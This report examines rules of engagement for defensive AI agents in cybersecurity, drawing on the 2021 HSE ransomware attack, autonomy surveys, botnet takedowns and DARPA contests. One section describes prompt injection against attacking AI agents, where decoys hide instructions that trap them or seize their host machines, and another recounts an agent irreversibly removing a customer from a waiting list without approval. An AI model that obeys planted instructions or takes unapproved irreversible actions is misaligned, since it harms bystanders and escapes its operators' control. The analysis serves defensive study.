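# Rules of Engagement for AI Agents Taking Irreversible Defensive Actions in Cyberspace

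## Defensive AI agents and the limits placed on them

A defensive AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions to protect computers, rather than only running a fixed script. It might disconnect a laptop, lock an account, repair a flaw in a program, or wipe a machine and rebuild it. Rules of engagement are instructions from a responsible authority saying when, where, how and against whom force or another restricted action may be used. Armed forces have long written them for soldiers, ships and aircraft, but writing them for software that guards a network is newer. The difficulty comes mostly from irreversible actions, whose effects nobody can undo in time to matter, and cross-boundary actions, which take effect on a computer the defender neither owns nor has permission to operate.

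### The attack on Ireland's health service

In May 2021 criminals attacked the Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides Ireland's public health services and has 54 acute hospitals and some 70,000 devices. Its board hired the consultancy PwC to reconstruct the events, and PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) gives a detailed timeline, in places to the minute. People made, or failed to make, the decisions that week, but the timeline shows what an AI agent in their place would have had to decide.

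The intrusion began on 18 March, when a member of staff opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. On 31 March, antivirus software on that workstation detected two tools that ransomware gangs commonly use. The software was in monitor mode, so it did not block them, and the HSE did not investigate. This would have been an agent's easiest decision in the incident, because cutting the workstation off the network would have disrupted only one person's working day.

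By 7 May the attackers had reached the HSE's servers, which store data and run programs for other machines. Over the next five days they got into seven hospitals. They probably entered one of these, which PwC calls Hospital A, through a known flaw that the hospital had not patched with a software update. Hospital A noticed the intrusion and, on 12 May, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed the settings of its firewall, which filters traffic entering and leaving the network. Such steps are called containment, which means limiting an intrusion by isolating machines, suspending accounts or blocking traffic. They worked, and Hospital A escaped the ransomware. But an AI agent that resets 4,500 hospital passwords may lock out someone who is treating a patient, so it is harder to justify letting the agent do this without asking first.

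Hospital A also asked the HSE about two internet addresses. On 13 May, HSE staff traced them to two of the HSE's own servers, but they mistook the direction of the attack and concluded that the suspicious activity had started at Hospital A. The attackers were in effect using the two servers as relays. A hijacked relay belongs to somebody else, often another victim, and attackers pass their traffic through it so that the next target sees the relay's address instead of theirs. A large set of hijacked machines under one operator's remote control is called a botnet. If both organisations had run agents with permission to strike at the source of an attack, Hospital A's agent would have hit the national health service and the HSE's agent would have hit Hospital A, while the attackers would have lost only the two relays.

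At about 01:00 on 14 May the attackers ran the ransomware, which encrypts files so that the owner cannot read them without a key. The first hospital reported trouble at 02:50. At 04:36 staff found encryption on servers in the HSE's data centre, and at 05:10 network specialists decided to cut all internal and external connections of the national health network. An agent watching the servers could have seen files changing at an abnormal rate within minutes of 01:00. It would not have been hard to decide whether to isolate the few machines affected at first. As the same pattern appeared in a second hospital and a third, the agent would have had to choose between isolating individual machines and disconnecting a whole hospital or the entire national health network.

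The HSE shut down its systems nationwide, which removed the attackers' access. Staff also lost access to patient records, clinical and laboratory systems, email and networked phones all at once, and went back to pen and paper. According to The Stack, a technology news site, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy. It is hard to say how much of this disruption came from the ransomware and how much from the shutdown, since the attack affected more than 80% of the HSE's computer systems and many would have failed anyway. Recovery took over four months.

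Another decision concerned data that had already left the network. On 13 May the attackers were packing HSE files into archives and opening a file-sharing website. An agent could have blocked that website from inside the network. With the attackers' password, it could also have logged in to their account and deleted the stolen copy from a computer owned by an uninvolved company. The HSE instead went to the High Court, which on 20 May issued an order against sharing or selling the data.

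Large hospitals still unplug computers to contain cyberattacks. *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026) describes an alert on 26 October 2026 that told employees to turn off and unplug all desktops. The hospital diverted ambulances for about two hours and stopped outpatient surgery for the day. A ransomware gang claimed to have compromised 36,000 machines. Hospital officials said the attack had reached only end-user devices and no core servers (EMS1, *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances*, 2026). If the officials are right, the shutdown was wider than the damage, though whoever ordered it that morning could not have been sure of that.

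### Scripts and agents

Security teams have automated parts of cyber defence for years. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) distinguishes agents from traditional automation by who or what makes the decision, regardless of the technique the software uses. Traditional automation executes actions that somebody approved in advance, usually as an if–then rule, while an agent assesses the situation and chooses among several permitted responses.

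For the workstation of 31 March, a script might have had a rule to disconnect any machine on which the tool appeared. That would have been right on the day, but the same rule would also disconnect a computer that runs a radiotherapy unit. An agent can look up what the machine is for, check whether neighbouring machines show the same tool, and then choose to disconnect it, suspend the user's account or keep watching. It can also choose badly, in a way that no engineer wrote down or reviewed.

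*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) explains that conventional monitoring compares a stream of data with fixed thresholds, while an agent, even before it responds, carries context over from earlier events, widens its search to related users and machines, and fetches more logs when something looks wrong. These abilities could have helped the HSE. On 13 May its security supplier pointed out that threats on at least 16 systems had gone unhandled since 7 May, and the security team responded by asking for the servers to be restarted.

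The number of AI agents in use for cyber defence depends on how an agent is defined. Yazdinejad and colleagues exclude systems that must wait for a person to confirm each action, and they describe fully agentic defence as still largely conceptual or at an early stage. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, working with the Alan Turing Institute, found that nobody had yet put an autonomous cyber defence system into operational use. Most progress since then has come from products in which the software chooses the response and a person approves it.

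### What security teams let agents do in 2026

The best single figure for this comes from Darktrace, which sells such products. For *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the company asked security leaders how much autonomy AI has in their security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Darktrace reports that its yearly survey covers more than 1,500 security leaders in 14 countries.

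| What AI may do | All respondents | Chief information security officers | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone, including some repairs | 14% | 18% | 9% |
| Act once a person approves | 70% | 75% | 58% |
| Recommend only | 13% | 5% | 27% |

The people who work most closely with the tools report the least autonomy. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate how much autonomy their own teams have enabled, which seems likely.

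A second survey, from the training organisation SANS, found a similar pattern. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 39% of practitioners use AI for automated incident response but only 7% call their deployment fully autonomous. Estimates of overall adoption vary much more. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (SANS Institute, 2026) reports that 79% of security operations centres use AI or machine-learning tools, whereas *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) cites research by the security firm Flashpoint in which only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI. "Use" can mean an analyst asking a chatbot to explain a log file, so the SANS Institute's finding that 36% of centres have built AI into a defined workflow is probably more informative.

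Security teams delegate investigation to AI more readily than any other task. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI in which 39% of respondents used AI for autonomous investigations and 55% of security alerts were never investigated by a human or a machine. Reading logs changes nothing on the network, so a mistaken investigation does little harm, and many alerts would otherwise go uninvestigated.

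More of Bromiley's respondents would trust AI to classify threats on its own (49%) than to respond to incidents (37%) or confirm that a threat is real (30%). This order is awkward because every containment step depends on that confirmation. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had misled them at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than twenty times. Only 17% formally track how often the tools raise false alarms, so many teams would struggle to judge whether their agent is reliable enough to be given more freedom. The reluctance extends beyond security. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval.

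### Do it, ask first, never

A rule of engagement permits an action, requires approval first, or forbids it. Permission can be conditional, such as allowing an action only on office laptops. An authority can also approve a whole class of actions in advance, which is called pre-authorisation. Current guidance for defenders includes all three kinds of rule, though it does not always use these terms.

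*Do it* covers fast, local containment. In Yazdinejad and colleagues' power-grid example, a system that detects malicious commands may isolate parts of the network, reroute control traffic, block suspicious outside sources and set up decoys without waiting for approval. It needs a person's authorisation to alter the logic of the protective relays or operate physical switches.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) gives the plainest statement of the rule that an agent should ask first. It accepts automated recovery but calls for human approval of any change that is "destructive or irreversible", such as restoring a system or rolling back data. Restoring a server is destructive in that it overwrites whatever is on it. The guidance also calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", a far broader category that, read literally,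 includes resetting a password and nearly every other containment step. Yet it also recommends running response playbooks "at machine speed", so somebody has to decide which state changes are small enough to proceed without approval. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asked organisations to set clear approval points for higher-risk activities, which leaves that decision to each organisation.

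The most common absolute prohibition on defensive agents is against acting outside the defender's own network. CSET wanted agents capable of making high-stakes decisions without prior approval, but still ruled out any action beyond the network under defence. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is much more restrictive and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Defending a hospital's servers probably would not qualify. Even where an agent is forbidden to take an action, the law determines whether a person may take it.

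A rule also differs from a technical permission. The six agencies imagine an agent that has write access to every file so that it can install patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying the evidence of what passed through the firewall. No one with authority had approved deleting the logs, but its account had the permissions to do so.

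Much of the argument about "never" concerns active defence, meaning defensive measures that engage the attacker. These range from decoys on one's own network, such as a fake server that exists only to attract intruders, to operations on the attacker's machines. Hack-back is a cross-boundary action by or for a victim against systems believed to belong to the attacker. The word "believed" is important in that definition, as the two HSE servers show. A NATO research group, which CSET quotes, pictured agents that would "destroy or degrade the enemy malware". Doing this is ordinary cleanup on the defender's own server but hack-back on the machine that sent the malware, even though the commands may be the same.

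### Waiting too long and acting too fast

Delay hurt the HSE twice, first in the six weeks between the first antivirus detection and the ransomware, and again in the four hours and ten minutes between the start of encryption and the decision to disconnect. Acting earlier would very likely have helped. Hospital A acted on 12 May and the Department of Health on 13 May, and both kept the ransomware off all or nearly all of their systems.

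Speed would not have helped with every action, though. An agent might have responded to the encryption at 01:30 by wiping the affected servers and rebuilding them from backup. The HSE copied its backups to offline tape only periodically, and PwC thought significant data loss would have been highly likely without a decryption key. The attackers released a key on 20 May, but by then the agent would have erased the encrypted files.

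*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a research paper that SANS published in May 2026, examines how outsiders can manipulate automated containment into disrupting the organisation it protects. If a hospital's agent disconnects every machine that shows signs of a certain tool, an attacker can disrupt the hospital just by planting those signs on the machines it needs most.

AI agents can harm bystanders even when there is no attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes a non-defensive agent that completed its user's task by removing another customer from a waiting list, without the user's approval, and could not put the customer back. The consequences are more serious when the bystander is a government. Yazdinejad and colleagues point out that automated blocking or rerouting can affect operators in other countries before anybody notifies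 them, and that international norms for cyberspace assume a human intention behind each act. A ministry that finds a foreign program deleting files on its server may be unable to tell whether the program belongs to a hospital or a rival's military.

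## Which defensive actions can be undone, and whose systems they touch

The two most important facts in deciding whether an agent may take a defensive action alone are whether the action can be undone and whose computer it changes. The grid below sorts ten actions by both, assuming ordinary conditions. Under different conditions, some would move to another row.

| | On the defender's own systems | On someone else's systems |
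|---|---|---|
| Usually reversible | Isolate a machine from the network; suspend an account; block an internet address | Redirect a botnet's traffic; order malware to stop running |
| Usually irreversible | Wipe a disk; destroy an encryption key; delete logs | Delete malware from a stranger's computer; disable an attacker's server by erasing it |

A technician can reconnect an isolated machine or reopen a suspended account with a single command. Restoring a wiped disk requires a copy of its data, and nobody can recompute a destroyed encryption key.

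The infected machines in a botnet regularly contact a command server for instructions. A defender can redirect this traffic by taking over the domain name or internet address the machines contact, an arrangement known as a sinkhole, and can undo the redirection by returning the name or address. Deleting the malware from the infected machines is harder to undo. Few owners would want the malware back, but a faulty deletion may also remove other files, and even a successful one removes evidence.

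An attacker whose server is switched off can switch it on again. Erasing the server is harder to undo, but it can also harm third parties. Ransomware gangs often keep their victims' decryption keys on such servers, so erasing one could destroy an unrelated hospital's only way of reading its own records.

The columns depend on permission more than on ownership. Cloud companies and hired security firms work on computers that belong to their clients, and their contracts often give them access in advance, according to *Into the Gray Zone*, a 2016 report from George Washington University. An agent run by a firm with such a contract can isolate a client's machine without unauthorized access. A defender can also harm outsiders through changes to its own network. In *Active Cyber Defense*, Denning and Strawser describe a group of network owners who each agree to block an address on their own network.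 The address sends both hostile and legitimate traffic, so the legitimate sender can no longer reach any of them.

### What an undo command cannot restore

Staff can reconnect an isolated machine, but they cannot give back a treatment that a patient missed while it was offline. The same command that cancels a radiotherapy session costs an office worker half an hour. So "reversible" describes a command together with the people who rely on the machine and the time they can wait:

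$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{restore}} < t_{\text{tolerate}}$$

Here $t_{\text{notice}}$ is the time until somebody realises the action was a mistake, $t_{\text{restore}}$ is the time needed to undo it, and $t_{\text{tolerate}}$ is how long the people affected can wait before they suffer a loss that cannot be repaired.

Suppose an agent wrongly isolates a receptionist's computer on a Monday morning. The receptionist complains within ten minutes, a technician reconnects the computer in another ten, and little is lost. If the computer instead delivers blood results to an emergency department, twenty minutes may be too long. If it monitors a vaccine refrigerator and the agent isolates it on a Saturday night, nobody may notice until Monday. The time to notice is probably the easiest delay to shorten, because the agent can tell a person straight away what it has done.

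A backup makes disk wiping more reversible, though seldom fully. If the last copy ran at 02:00 and the agent wipes the disk at 17:00, fifteen hours of work are lost. The copy may also contain the intruder's tools. The HSE's attackers were inside for eight weeks before they ran the ransomware, so restoring a recent backup of an affected machine could have brought their tools back. Restoring also takes time, and the HSE's recovery took four months even with a decryption key.

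An agent might destroy an encryption key to stop a thief from reading encrypted files. This affects more data than wiping a disk, because it makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable, including the backups. Amazon's cloud service waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a key, and the customer can cancel the deletion during that time. Nobody can use the key while deletion is pending, so the defender gets most of the protection immediately and can still reverse the decision. Antivirus software does something similar when it quarantines a suspicious file instead of deleting it.

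Evidence is the loss that defenders most easily overlook. A computer that has been switched off can be switched on again, but the contents of its working memory are gone, including which programs were running, which connections were open, and sometimes an encryption key. During the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of May 2017, the French researcher Adrien Guinet found that some Windows XP machines still held in memory the numbers needed to rebuild the decryption key, provided nobody had restarted them. Isolating a machine while leaving the power on preserves its memory, but does not stop ransomware that is already encrypting the disk. An agent that sees files changing by the second may therefore have to switch the machine off to save the data, even though this destroys the evidence in memory.

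Waiting can destroy evidence as well, since many devices overwrite their logs after some days or weeks.

A rule that allows all isolation and forbids all wiping would permit some isolations that could cause irreversible harm and block some wipes that can be undone. A better rule might allow a wipe only when there is a tested backup from the past day and a stored full image of the disk, and forbid isolating any machine that a patient's treatment depends on.

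### Denning's four distinctions

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, has done much to distinguish active defence from hack-back. Her *Framework and Principles for Active Cyber Defense* (2013) borrows the concept from air defence, where shooting down a missile is active and camouflaging the target is passive. She developed the analogy further in a 2017 chapter with the philosopher Bradley Strawser. They define active defence as direct action against a specific threat. Most of it is routine and confined to the defender's own systems. Even a login page that locks an account after three wrong passwords has an active element.

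Active defences can be classified in four ways. Their *scope* is internal if the effects stay on the defender's own network and external otherwise. *Cooperation* depends on whether the owner of the affected network knows and consents. The *type of effect* may be sharing information about a threat, collecting more of it, blocking hostile activity, or neutralising the source of the attack, which is called "preemptive". *Automation* depends on whether key steps need a person.

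The US action against Coreflood in April 2011 shows how the distinctions work. Coreflood was a botnet of more than two million computers that harvested passwords and financial information. A federal court in Connecticut allowed a nonprofit, the Internet Systems Consortium, to replace the criminals' command servers with its own. When an infected machine connected, the new server sent a command that stopped the malware. The malware restarted at every reboot and connected again, so the server sent the command again each time.

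The other case began in 2011, when a hacker based in Russia infected 300 to 400 computers in Georgian government agencies. Officials blocked the connections and cleaned the machines, but the hacker kept attacking. The officials then let the hacker infect one more computer, where they had left spyware inside an archive titled "Georgian-NATO Agreement". The hacker took and opened the archive, and the spyware sent the government pictures from the hacker's webcam.

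| Distinction | Coreflood | Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mostly external | Mostly internal, apart from the spyware |
| Cooperation | None when stopping the malware; owners' consent when removing it | None for the spyware |
| Type of effect | Sharing, collecting, blocking, preemptive | Collecting and blocking |
| Automation | People planned it; servers sent the orders | People set the bait; the spyware did the rest |

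Denning and Strawser then use principles from just war theory to judge when an active defence is ethical. The defender needs lawful authority. Any harm the defender causes must be necessary to stop the attack and proportionate to the harm it prevents. The defender may not deliberately target bystanders, but may accept some unintended harm to them if it is small enough compared with the good achieved.

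The argument about bystanders rests on a comparison with air defence. Intercepting a rocket may scatter debris over civilians, and most people accept that risk if the rocket would have done worse. Shutting down a bystander's hijacked computer usually harms property rather than the person, and the harm is usually brief and can be compensated. If the rocket interception is permissible, some shutdowns must be too. However, some computers run life support or power grids, and an action may be impermissible if nobody can reasonably estimate its effects.

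Much of this depends on the harm being temporary, but none of the four distinctions covers whether an action can be undone. In 2017, a program called BrickerBot permanently destroyed insecure devices to keep them out of botnets. Coreflood's stop command left machines working normally, yet both were external, non-cooperative, preemptive and automatic. The difference between them appears only later, when someone weighs proportionality. That may be good enough for a person with time to think, but an agent's rules have to settle the question beforehand, so the grid gives reversibility its own axis.

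They think many automatic defences are permissible. If an attack is about to make a power generator explode, for example, an automatic block that works is morally better than a manual one that arrives too late. But they think defenders should not automate where doing so would create too great a risk of impermissible harm, even if the defence then becomes useless.

### The spectrum in *Into the Gray Zone*

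The George Washington University report ranks active defences from low impact and risk to high. Firewalls and software updates fall below the low end because they are passive defences. The ranking starts with sharing information about threats and with honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract intruders so that defenders can watch them. Feeding intruders false information and hunting for those already inside the network come next.

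Actions in the middle of the range begin to reach beyond the defender's own network. A beacon, for example, is code hidden in a sensitive file. The milder kind alerts the owner when someone removes the file, while the more aggressive kind sends back information about the computers the stolen file passes through. Defenders may also gather intelligence in criminal marketplaces, for instance by checking whether a bank's customer records are for sale.

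Botnet takedowns, sanctions and indictments, "white-hat ransomware", and "rescue missions" to recover stolen data are at the high end of the range. *Into the Gray Zone* reserves these for companies working closely with a government. Hacking back to disrupt or destroy counts as offence and falls outside the range.

A single scale is easy to use, but it hides why an action is risky. In white-hat ransomware, for example, defenders with legal authorisation would encrypt files on a third party's computer that holds stolen data in transit, and the computer's owner would have to return the data to get the files back. In theory this is fully reversible, because the defenders hold the key. But the third party could be a national health service, as with the two hijacked HSE servers, and the HSE took months to recover from ransomware even with a key.

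The report distinguishes rescue missions from hack-back because the defender intends to retrieve data, not to do damage. It advises against both, partly because thieves usually make copies of the data. A server's owner who sees an intruder opening files cannot observe the intruder's intent, so an agent's operator should probably treat the two as the same action.

### Cleaning other people's machines

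Defenders have acted on strangers' computers often enough for some patterns to appear.

| Case | Who authorised it | Scale | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia worm, 2003 | Nobody | No reliable count | Its traffic overloaded networks |
| No-IP seizure, 2014 | US federal court, at Microsoft's request | 1.8 million customers affected, by No-IP's count | Legitimate services failed for days |
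| BrickerBot, 2017 | Nobody | More than 10 million devices, by its author's unconfirmed claim | It destroyed the devices |
| Emotet removal, 2021 | Police and prosecutors in several countries | A botnet of more than 1.6 million computers | Other malware stayed behind |
| Web-shell removal, 2021 | US federal court | Hundreds of servers | The flaws stayed open |
| PlugX removal, 2024–25 | US federal court; French prosecutors | About 4,258 US computers and networks | Flash drives stayed infected |

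Whoever wrote the Welchia worm seems to have meant well. In August 2003 it entered computers through the same Windows flaw as another worm, Blaster, then deleted Blaster, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. But its searches for more machines to repair flooded networks, disrupting check-in at Air Canada and, in September, the system that the US State Department used to check visa applicants. Welchia was programmed to delete itself in 2004, which was a sensible precaution but did nothing to limit the traffic in the first week.

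BrickerBot logged in to cameras, routers and similar devices with factory-set passwords and overwrote their storage, without trying to repair them. Its author, known as Janit0r, argued that manufacturers had left these devices open to botnets and that destroying them protected everyone else. In July 2017 Janit0r claimed responsibility for an outage in India that took some 60,000 modems offline and cut off internet access for people who had not made the devices.

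Court approval did not stop Microsoft from cutting off legitimate customers of No-IP in 2014. No-IP gives a fixed name to computers whose internet addresses keep changing, such as home security cameras, and criminals used some of the names to control malware. In June of that year a federal court in Nevada gave Microsoft control of more than twenty of No-IP's domains without first hearing the company. Microsoft planned to block some 18,000 malicious names and let the rest through, but its servers failed to answer for the rest. No-IP counted about four million names, so fewer than one in two hundred were targets. Microsoft returned the domains within days and later accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals. The grid lists redirection as reversible, and Microsoft did reverse it, but returning the domains could not undo the outage customers had already suffered.

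Police acted in two stages against Emotet, a botnet that installed other gangs' malware, including ransomware. In January 2021 they took over its servers, and infected computers downloaded, as a routine update, a file that the German federal police had written. The file made the computers connect to police servers instead of the criminals' servers, a reversible step that removed most of the urgency. The same file took the irreversible step of removing Emotet three months later, on 25 April. German police wanted the interval to secure evidence and to give owners time to clean their machines properly.

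Also in early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, and installed web shells, small scripts that let them return. Many owners removed the scripts after the flaws became public, but hundreds remained at the end of March. On 13 April the FBI sent a command through each web shell telling the server to delete only that file, identified by its unique path. FBI agents had first copied the web shells, so the evidence survived. Justice Department (2021) acknowledges that the operation did not patch the flaws or look for other hacking tools.

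This matters because an owner who finds a web shell knows to look for whatever else the hackers installed. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* reports that the FBI did not inform the owners or get their consent beforehand. It emailed them afterwards where it could find an address, and otherwise asked internet providers to pass the message on. An owner who never got the message would have been safer from one hacking group but less likely to notice the others.

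The Justice Department also announced a January 2024 operation that neutralised a botnet run by Russian military intelligence on hundreds of small routers. The FBI changed the routers' firewall settings to lock the hackers out, and owners could restore the old settings with a factory reset.

The best-documented case involves PlugX, malware that lets hackers steal files and run commands on an infected computer. One version, which US investigators attribute to a Chinese state-sponsored group, spreads between computers on flash drives. By 2023 its operators no longer controlled the internet address that infected machines contacted. Two researchers at the French security company Sekoia acquired the address for seven dollars. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that it received connections from more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries within six months.

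Sekoia also found that a single web response would make PlugX delete itself from any of the infected computers. Anyone else could have bought the control server's IP address for seven dollars and sent the machines something worse, which was a reason to act quickly. But according to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*, Sekoia did not send the response because of the legal implications, and approached law enforcement and national response teams instead.

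The worm's built-in delete command cleans the computer but leaves the flash drive infected, so the worm may return when somebody plugs the drive in again. The researchers could instead write their own program, which could clean the drive too if it was plugged in at the time. Aimé and Meslay call that option "very intrusive" because it rearranges the user's folders and removes the files that PlugX had set aside to steal. Those files might be the owner's best record of what the hackers wanted. The operation mostly used the built-in command, even though the clean-up would be incomplete.

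In the United States, the FBI needed a warrant to delete the PlugX malware from infected computers. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, from December 2024, describes a command that deletes the files PlugX created and the settings that start it with the computer, stops the program, and then deletes the program, its folder and the temporary script used to remove it. The FBI tested the command and found that it affected no legitimate files and sent back no content. The warrant covered only US computers, lasted 14 days and forbade copying the owners' files. The FBI renewed it repeatedly, obtaining nine warrants in all, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025. It asked the court for permission to delay notifying owners until 11 January, because early publicity might have helped the hackers change the malware.

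Other countries could choose whether to have their infected machines cleaned. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data about their infected networks, 22 expressed interest in a clean-up, and ten carried one out. Sekoia's portal sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 IP addresses. The average of nearly eleven per address suggests that many computers shared an address or that some were infected again, so a defender can't tell from the number of addresses how many machines an action has touched.

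The narrow deletions that courts approved have a much better record than the work of self-appointed defenders, but the No-IP case suggests that court approval is not the only reason. Microsoft had a judge's permission and still cut off people unconnected to the malware, because its method sent every customer's traffic through its own servers. The PlugX and web-shell commands could reach only infected machines, and they removed only the malware. This is close to what *Active Cyber Defense* (Herpig, 2023) recommends, which is that governments understand the adversary's systems in technical depth, test their tools meticulously and target precisely. The courts added a written plan, a time limit and a duty to notify. The Coreflood operation was more cautious still and deleted nothing, partly because its operators feared side effects on the infected computers.

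These successes may be slightly overstated, because most of the evidence that nothing broke comes from the agencies that ran the operations. Owners of PlugX-infected computers typically did not know about the infection, so someone whose computer failed that week would have had no reason to blame the FBI.

An agent could carry out the last step of any of these operations, and in a sense software already did, since servers sent the commands automatically. People spent months preparing the operations, and for PlugX this included testing an irreversible command.

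### Defences that turn on an attacking AI agent

Attackers also use AI agents, which have a weakness that human hackers lack. An agent decides what to do next by reading text from the system it is attacking, and the defender controls that text. The defender can therefore use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI model reads so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. Prompt injection is usually used to attack AI systems, but *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) uses it for defence.

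The Mantis system sets up decoy services with obvious flaws. When an attacking agent exploits a decoy, Mantis hides instructions in the reply, where a person looking at the screen would not see them. In passive mode, the instructions lead the agent into a tarpit, an endless tree of fake folders with promising names, where it keeps searching while its owner pays for the computing time. In active mode, they get the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the machine running the agent.

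The researchers tested Mantis against openly available attack agents running on 2024 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They kept the attackers on virtual machines without general internet access. Mantis succeeded more than 95% of the time by a fairly strict standard, which required both that the attack fail and that the sabotage work. None of the agents in the tarpit tried to turn back.

Mantis's tarpit and active modes belong in different columns of the grid. The tarpit runs on the defender's own server, and the defender can end it by closing a connection. It costs the attacker money, though if the attacker is using a stolen account, the account's owner pays instead. The active mode is fully automatic hack-back, because Mantis takes control before it involves a person, if it involves one at all.

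Denning and Strawser class the Georgian spyware as a non-cooperative counterstrike, even though they find the hacker at least complicit for having stolen and opened the file. The similar excuse that the attacker's own AI agent ran the command is weaker, because the agent may be running on a computer whose owner knows nothing about the attack. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* points out that organised hackers often work through commercial cloud services and hijacked home routers.

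The trigger is also less certain than the success rate suggests. Mantis uses the exploitation of a decoy to check a visitor's intentions, which is reasonable when the visitor breaks through a login page. But the decoy file server requires only an anonymous login, which many public file servers have long offered. A researcher whose indexing program logs in this way might lose control of the machine it runs on.

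The 2024 results may also no longer hold. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection. It also describes the active mode of Mantis as not generally applicable, because it can count as hack-back, and says the same of BlackSea, a later system that plants booby-trapped files on a decoy. Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. An attack agent called Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed the signs to look for, and 19% of the time when they did not.

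Much of the newer work confines the defence to the defender's own systems. *Rouxii* (2026) describes traps by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues that exploit the biases and memory limits of AI models, mostly without prompt injection, and that reportedly protected all eleven practice machines in a test. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) explains that such traps send the agent after false leads until it wastes its budget and reports wrong findings to its operator. *AgentTrap* (2026) adapts its false replies to what the agent has just done, and the researchers tested it on eight attack agents. In one example, the decoy asks for an API key, the credential that lets a program use a paid AI service, and the agent hands over its own. Receiving the key changes nothing on anyone else's system, but using it would, and the key may have been stolen from someone else.

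The method in *Say Shibboleth* only collects information. Its decoys require visitors to fill in forms and wait for replies, and how an agent does this helps identify the AI model behind it. The method picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, but it does not identify who is running the model.

These results weaken the case for letting an agent counterattack. If a tarpit or a decoy already stops the attack, taking over the attacker's machine fails the test of necessity, however well it works. A takeover might still help identify the attacker, but that is an investigation, and a person usually has time to approve it.

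Defensive actions confined to the defender's own systems can still put bystanders at risk. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence in which a router, once it has confirmed that a visitor is an attacker, sends all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The attacker's exploit may work there while the real system stays intact. If an online pharmacy's router mistook a customer for an attacker, the customer's order would go to the copy, and no medicine would arrive. The pharmacy could recover the order from the copy and send the medicine late, provided somebody noticed in time.

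## What fully automated cyber reasoning systems have done without approval

Repairing a flaw in one's own software belongs in the safest corner of the grid because the repair takes effect on the defender's own machine, and the defender can usually undo it by reinstalling the old version. A cyber reasoning system is software that finds, proves and repairs security flaws without human help. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has run two large contests between such systems. In the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, the systems installed their own repairs on running programs while rival systems attacked those programs. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, the systems repaired copies of real open-source software, and the organisers graded the repairs.

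### From flaw to patch

A cyber reasoning system repeatedly searches for a flaw, proves that the flaw is real, then writes, tests and deploys a patch. A bug in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, illustrates these steps. PHP's range() function takes two values and lists the numbers between them.

Most systems search by fuzzing, or running a program on vast numbers of slightly altered inputs until one makes it misbehave. Newer systems also have a language model read the code and suggest where a flaw might be. A proof of a flaw is an input that triggers it. For example, calling range(9.9, []), with an empty list as the second value, makes PHP treat a non-text value as text and crash. Requiring a proof removes most false alarms, because anyone can run the input and see whether the program crashes.

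The system then changes the code, rebuilds the program, reruns the proof to confirm that the crash is gone, and runs the project's tests to check that everything else still works. If anything fails, it tries another patch. Once a patch passes, the system can install it.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compares two patches for the PHP bug. Both stop the crash and pass the existing tests. The patch from PHP's developers corrects how the function recognises text. The other adds a stricter check that also rejects range(9.9, '0'), which should work because PHP converts the text '0' into a number. A website that relied on this behaviour would break after the update, even though the system that installed the patch would have recorded a success.

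Le and colleagues argue that a patch that stops the proof of a flaw from working but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and hides the flaw. This claim seems too strong for the PHP bug, where the patch did remove the crash and some owners would accept a broken feature in exchange. It does fit patches that block one proof but leave the flaw open to others.

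### The 2016 contest

In August 2016 seven machines competed in Las Vegas for eleven hours, or 96 rounds, without human help. Each defended its own copies of the same small network programs, which contained planted flaws and were new to the competitors. In each round a machine could patch its own copies and attack its six rivals' copies.

The contest's scoring rules decided how much a patch was worth. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, who helped design them, give the score for each program in each round as

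$$\text{score} = \text{availability} \times \text{security} \times \text{evaluation}$$

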